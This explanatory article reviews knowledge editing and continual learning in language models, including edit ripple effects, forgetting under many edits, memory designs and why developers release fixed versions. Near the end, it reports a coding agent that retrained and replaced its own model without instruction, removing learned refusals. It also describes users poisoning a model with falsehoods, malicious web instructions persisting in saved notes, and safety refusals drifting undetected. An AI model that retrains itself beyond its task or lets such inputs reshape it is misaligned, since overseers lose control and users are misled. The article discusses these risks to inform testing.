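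Later tests in more realistic conditions gave much lower scores. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that earlier tests had fed the model the right answer token by token as it wrote, and cut off its reply at the length of the right answer. A model could therefore pass with "April 1st" even if it would have continued "ends at noon on April 2nd". Published success rates were around 96%, but six editing methods succeeded only 38.5% of the time on average when they had to correct a seven-billion-weight Llama 2 model's wrong answers in ordinary question answering.

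### What should change along with the fact

An edit should do more than make the model answer "Reyes" when someone asks who runs Acme. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) sets out six kinds of question to ask after an edit. The table applies them to Acme.

| What the question tests | Question | Right answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
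| Logical consequences | Which company does Tom Reyes run? | Acme |
| Facts about the new person | Where did Acme's chief executive study? | Reyes's university, not Berg's |
| Facts that lead to Acme | Who runs the company that owns the Acme Tower? | Tom Reyes |
| Other names for Acme | Who runs Acme Holdings? | Tom Reyes |
| Earlier facts that remain true | Who else has run Acme? | Anna Berg |
| Facts the change doesn't affect | Where is Acme's head office? | The same city as before |

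One study tested ROME and two other editing methods on models with up to 20 billion weights. It counted only edits that had worked, and only questions whose underlying facts the model already knew. Average accuracy still ranged from 38% to 66%. Stating the new fact in the prompt was more accurate than editing, by 29 percentage points for a LLaMA model with seven billion weights.

Well-known subjects were harder to edit consistently. After edits with ROME, GPT-J got 54% of the logical consequences right for randomly chosen subjects but only 5.5% for popular ones, probably because it had more related facts about popular subjects to change. Cohen and colleagues found that when ROME failed, the model kept its old answer in only 20–27% of cases. In the rest, it declined to answer or gave a new wrong answer.

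Training on examples can spread a change more widely, but it can also alter answers that should stay the same. Zheng and colleagues used their Synapse method to teach Llama 3.1 a hundred altered facts. When they trained it only on questions about those facts, it correctly answered 76% of new questions about the consequences, but its accuracy on questions that the changes should not have affected fell from 54% to 10%. Adding examples of unaffected facts raised that accuracy to 52%, and the model still did just as well on the consequences. For Acme, the training examples would need to include the head office as well as the new chief executive.

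### Damage from many edits

Small side effects add up. Suppose each of 1,000 edits moves an unrelated company's value by 2% of a full edit, in a random direction. Together, the edits would typically move it by about 63% of a full edit, which could easily change the model's answers about that company.

In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) made successive edits to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. With the editing method ROME, the models at first gradually lost earlier edits and general ability. Then a single edit left the model unable to absorb new facts, recall earlier edits or do ordinary language tasks. The decline began between 100 and 1,000 edits. The disabling edits changed the edited layer's weights about 400 times as much as normal ones. MEMIT, a successor that spreads each edit over several layers, failed in the same two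 phases.

Yang and colleagues also tried 1,000 successive edits on three models. ROME's success rate dropped to 0.1% on all of them, and the average across methods was about 9%. A form of fine-tuning did best, at about 40%, but the edited models kept at most a fifth of their correct answers to unrelated questions. GRACE, which stores edits outside the original weights, preserved all the unrelated answers, but the models learned only about 2% of the new ones.

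Newer methods still work after far longer sequences of edits, and *More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines why. Several of the longest-lasting methods track the average and variation of the changes that past edits called for, and use these statistics to rescale each new edit. This keeps every edit small and reduces interference between successive edits. In tests with 20,000 edits to an eight-billion-weight Llama 3 model, performance collapsed when the rescaling was removed. Edits even worked better when others had come before them, because the statistics had become more accurate. The researchers' own method, StableEdit, therefore starts with some practice edits.

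Other methods change where the edits go. *HiEdit* (2026) edits different layers for different facts, and its case studies show the same Llama model still giving correct answers from both early and recent edits after 20,000 edits. *EngramEdit* (2026) stores updates in a separate memory that the model reads from, and recall stayed high through 5,000 edits, including on reworded questions.

Such results depend on which facts the researchers edit. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) deals with several edits to the same subject. In its tests on Llama 3.1, the overall score of a method called RoSE fell from 67% after 20 edits to 59% after 40. Real updates often change several facts about one subject. For example, a company that replaces its chief executive may also move its head office and sell a division.

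### Teaching facts one after another

An alternative to calculating an edit is to fine-tune the model on each new fact as it arrives. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model twenty invented facts in sequence. One was that zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10°C. They then asked the model questions that required using a fact, such as whether a zorvathine container could hold liquid nitrogen.

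After being taught twenty facts in sequence, a model trained by repeating each fact in two fixed formats correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen. A model trained on 24 varied examples of each fact correctly answered 46%. Using varied examples to teach the later facts raised accuracy on an earlier fact by 38 percentage points, while using them to teach the earlier fact itself had no clear effect.

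The model still partly retained some of the lost facts. When it had been taught a fact by repetition and now failed every question about it, the statement of that fact typically kept 69% of the log-probability it had gained in training. Further training might therefore restore such facts quickly, but users would get wrong answers until then.

Even 46% after twenty facts is far too low for a chatbot that has to follow the news. If each update erased just 0.1% of what the model retained from earlier updates, then after 1,000 updates it would keep only 37% of what it learned from the first. To keep 90%, it could lose no more than about 0.01% per update.

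### Designs for learning during use

Systems designed for continual learning differ mainly in where they put new information. In SEAL (2025), a model writes training examples from a new text and trains on them, and reinforcement learning trains it to write the kinds of examples that help most. Sparse memory layers contain many slots, and each input uses only a few, so training on a new fact can leave most slots unchanged. Test-time training changes some weights while the model processes an input. Nested learning divides a network into parts that update at different speeds. Other systems leave the main weights fixed and either add a small set of weights for each document or keep written notes.

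| Design | What persists | How it can forget |
|---|---|---|
| Self-generated training data | Changed weights | Later training overwrites earlier facts |
| Sparse memory layers | Changed memory slots | New facts use the same slots |
| Test-time training | Often nothing after the input ends | The system resets the weights |
| Nested learning | Mainly what reaches the slower parts | New input overwrites the faster parts |
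| Add-on weights for a document | The added weights | The system loads the wrong set or none |
| Written notes | Text outside the model | The system rewrites, deletes or fails to find a note |

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods of updating Qwen3-8B with facts that changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. Each method updated the model three times, with about 500 changed facts each time. The researchers then asked about changed and unchanged facts and scored the model's answers from 0 to 1 by how closely their wording matched the right answer.

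GEPA, a method that rewrites the model's instructions without changing its weights, scored highest on changed facts, but its best score was only 0.24. Its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. The system kept rewriting one set of instructions and was not rewarded for preserving facts that hadn't changed. Storing each fact as a separate dated note should avoid this kind of loss.

Training the model while holding it close to its previous version cut its score on unchanged facts from about 0.30 to 0.15, even though this constraint should limit forgetting. Reinforcement learning gave the largest gain on changed facts of any method that altered the weights (6.2 points after one update) and caused no matching loss on unchanged ones, but it needed someone to supply the right answers. Two other methods preserved old facts well but taught the model almost nothing new: Cartridges, which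 adds a small set of weights for new material, and a form of test-time training that resets after each input.

The same experiments suggest that written notes can teach a model some practical skills. A playbook of lessons from earlier attempts raised a 32-billion-weight Qwen model's success rate on three-step email tasks from 32% to 47%. Training an eight-billion-weight model on a stronger model's successful attempts raised its success rate from zero to 40%. On ten-step tasks, both systems nearly always failed.

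A larger model can sometimes improve itself by changing its own weights. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, gave a Qwen3.5 model access to its 27 billion weights, its graded answers to mathematics problems and tools for testing changes. They blocked ordinary training, so the model had to work out each change itself. Its best edit raised accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, partly because fewer answers got stuck repeating a sentence until they ran out of space. In five of eight sessions, it withdrew its edit after testing it. Smaller versions did worse, and the one with nine billion weights submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

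This experiment did not involve new facts. Each session also began from the original weights, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can accumulate changes over months of use.

### Why developers release fixed versions

Although OpenAI and Anthropic say they are working on continual learning, no leading laboratory appears to have announced a general chatbot whose weights change as people use it. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main obstacle is "loss of certification", not computing time. A changed model needs new benchmark results, integration tests and outside approvals. If a full evaluation takes two weeks, a developer that updates its model daily will release fourteen more versions before it has results for the first.

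The same work proposes updates that leave the released model file unchanged. That could simplify distribution, but any update that teaches a model something must change its behaviour. Earlier test results would then describe its behaviour before the update, even if the file were identical.

Users could also teach the model falsehoods. Someone hoping to move Acme's share price might tell it repeatedly that Reyes had resigned. The developer could wait for a reliable published source before accepting such a claim, but then the model would be learning from publishers rather than from its users.

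Continued learning could also leak private information. If a user mentions an unannounced merger and the model is trained on the conversation, it might reveal the merger to someone else. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026, describes experiments in which a coding agent with a routine maintenance task retrained and replaced the model it was running on, although nobody had told it to. The experiments showed that training started by an agent can store information that someone can later extract and remove a model's learned refusals.

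Behaviour can also drift too slowly for routine tests to catch. Suppose a model refuses 95% of dangerous requests, and each update lowers that rate by 0.1 percentage points. A developer would need about 750,000 test requests per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect of one update. After 100 updates the rate would be 85%, and about 140 requests per version would be enough to detect the change from the original. Developers should therefore compare each new version with the original as well as with the one before it.

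### The risks of written notes

A deployed system can change even when its model's weights stay fixed. A chatbot that saves notes can save a false claim and repeat it in every later conversation that uses the note. If users share the notes, one person's secret can reach another. The chatbot could also save instructions from a malicious web page, which would then affect its behavior long after it read the page. Safety tests on a chatbot with an empty memory are weak evidence of how it will behave after six months of notes.

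Notes are still easier to control than weights. A developer can read a note, record where it came from, restrict it to one user and delete it if it is wrong. Removing a fact from the weights is harder, and traces may remain, as they did in the experiment by O'Neill and colleagues. Notes are no less likely than weights to contain mistakes, so their main advantage is that people can find and fix those mistakes more easily.

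### What would show that continual learning works

A convincing demonstration would compare a fixed copy of a model with an updating one, as in the news experiment described earlier. But it would involve real users, last at least six months and include 1,000 or more updates to the weights. Each month, testers would ask both copies about facts from every earlier month, so that forgetting would appear as lower scores on older updates. They would include all six kinds of question from the Acme table.

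The testers would also try to corrupt the system. Using ordinary accounts, they could repeat harmless false claims and mention invented private codes, then try to obtain both from other accounts. If none of 300 codes came out, the testers could be 95% confident that the true leakage rate for such codes was below about 1%. They should then ask the developer to delete some of the codes and check whether they could still recover the deleted ones by other methods, such as examining the probabilities the model assigns to them.

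The updating system would pass if it did better than the fixed copy on changed facts, matched it on old facts and safety tests, and was no easier to corrupt. The developer should also report how long each update took to check before release. If the checks took weeks, the system would amount to a faster schedule of fixed releases, and a user who corrected it about Acme's chief executive would still see the old name the next day unless the chatbot had saved a note of the correction.
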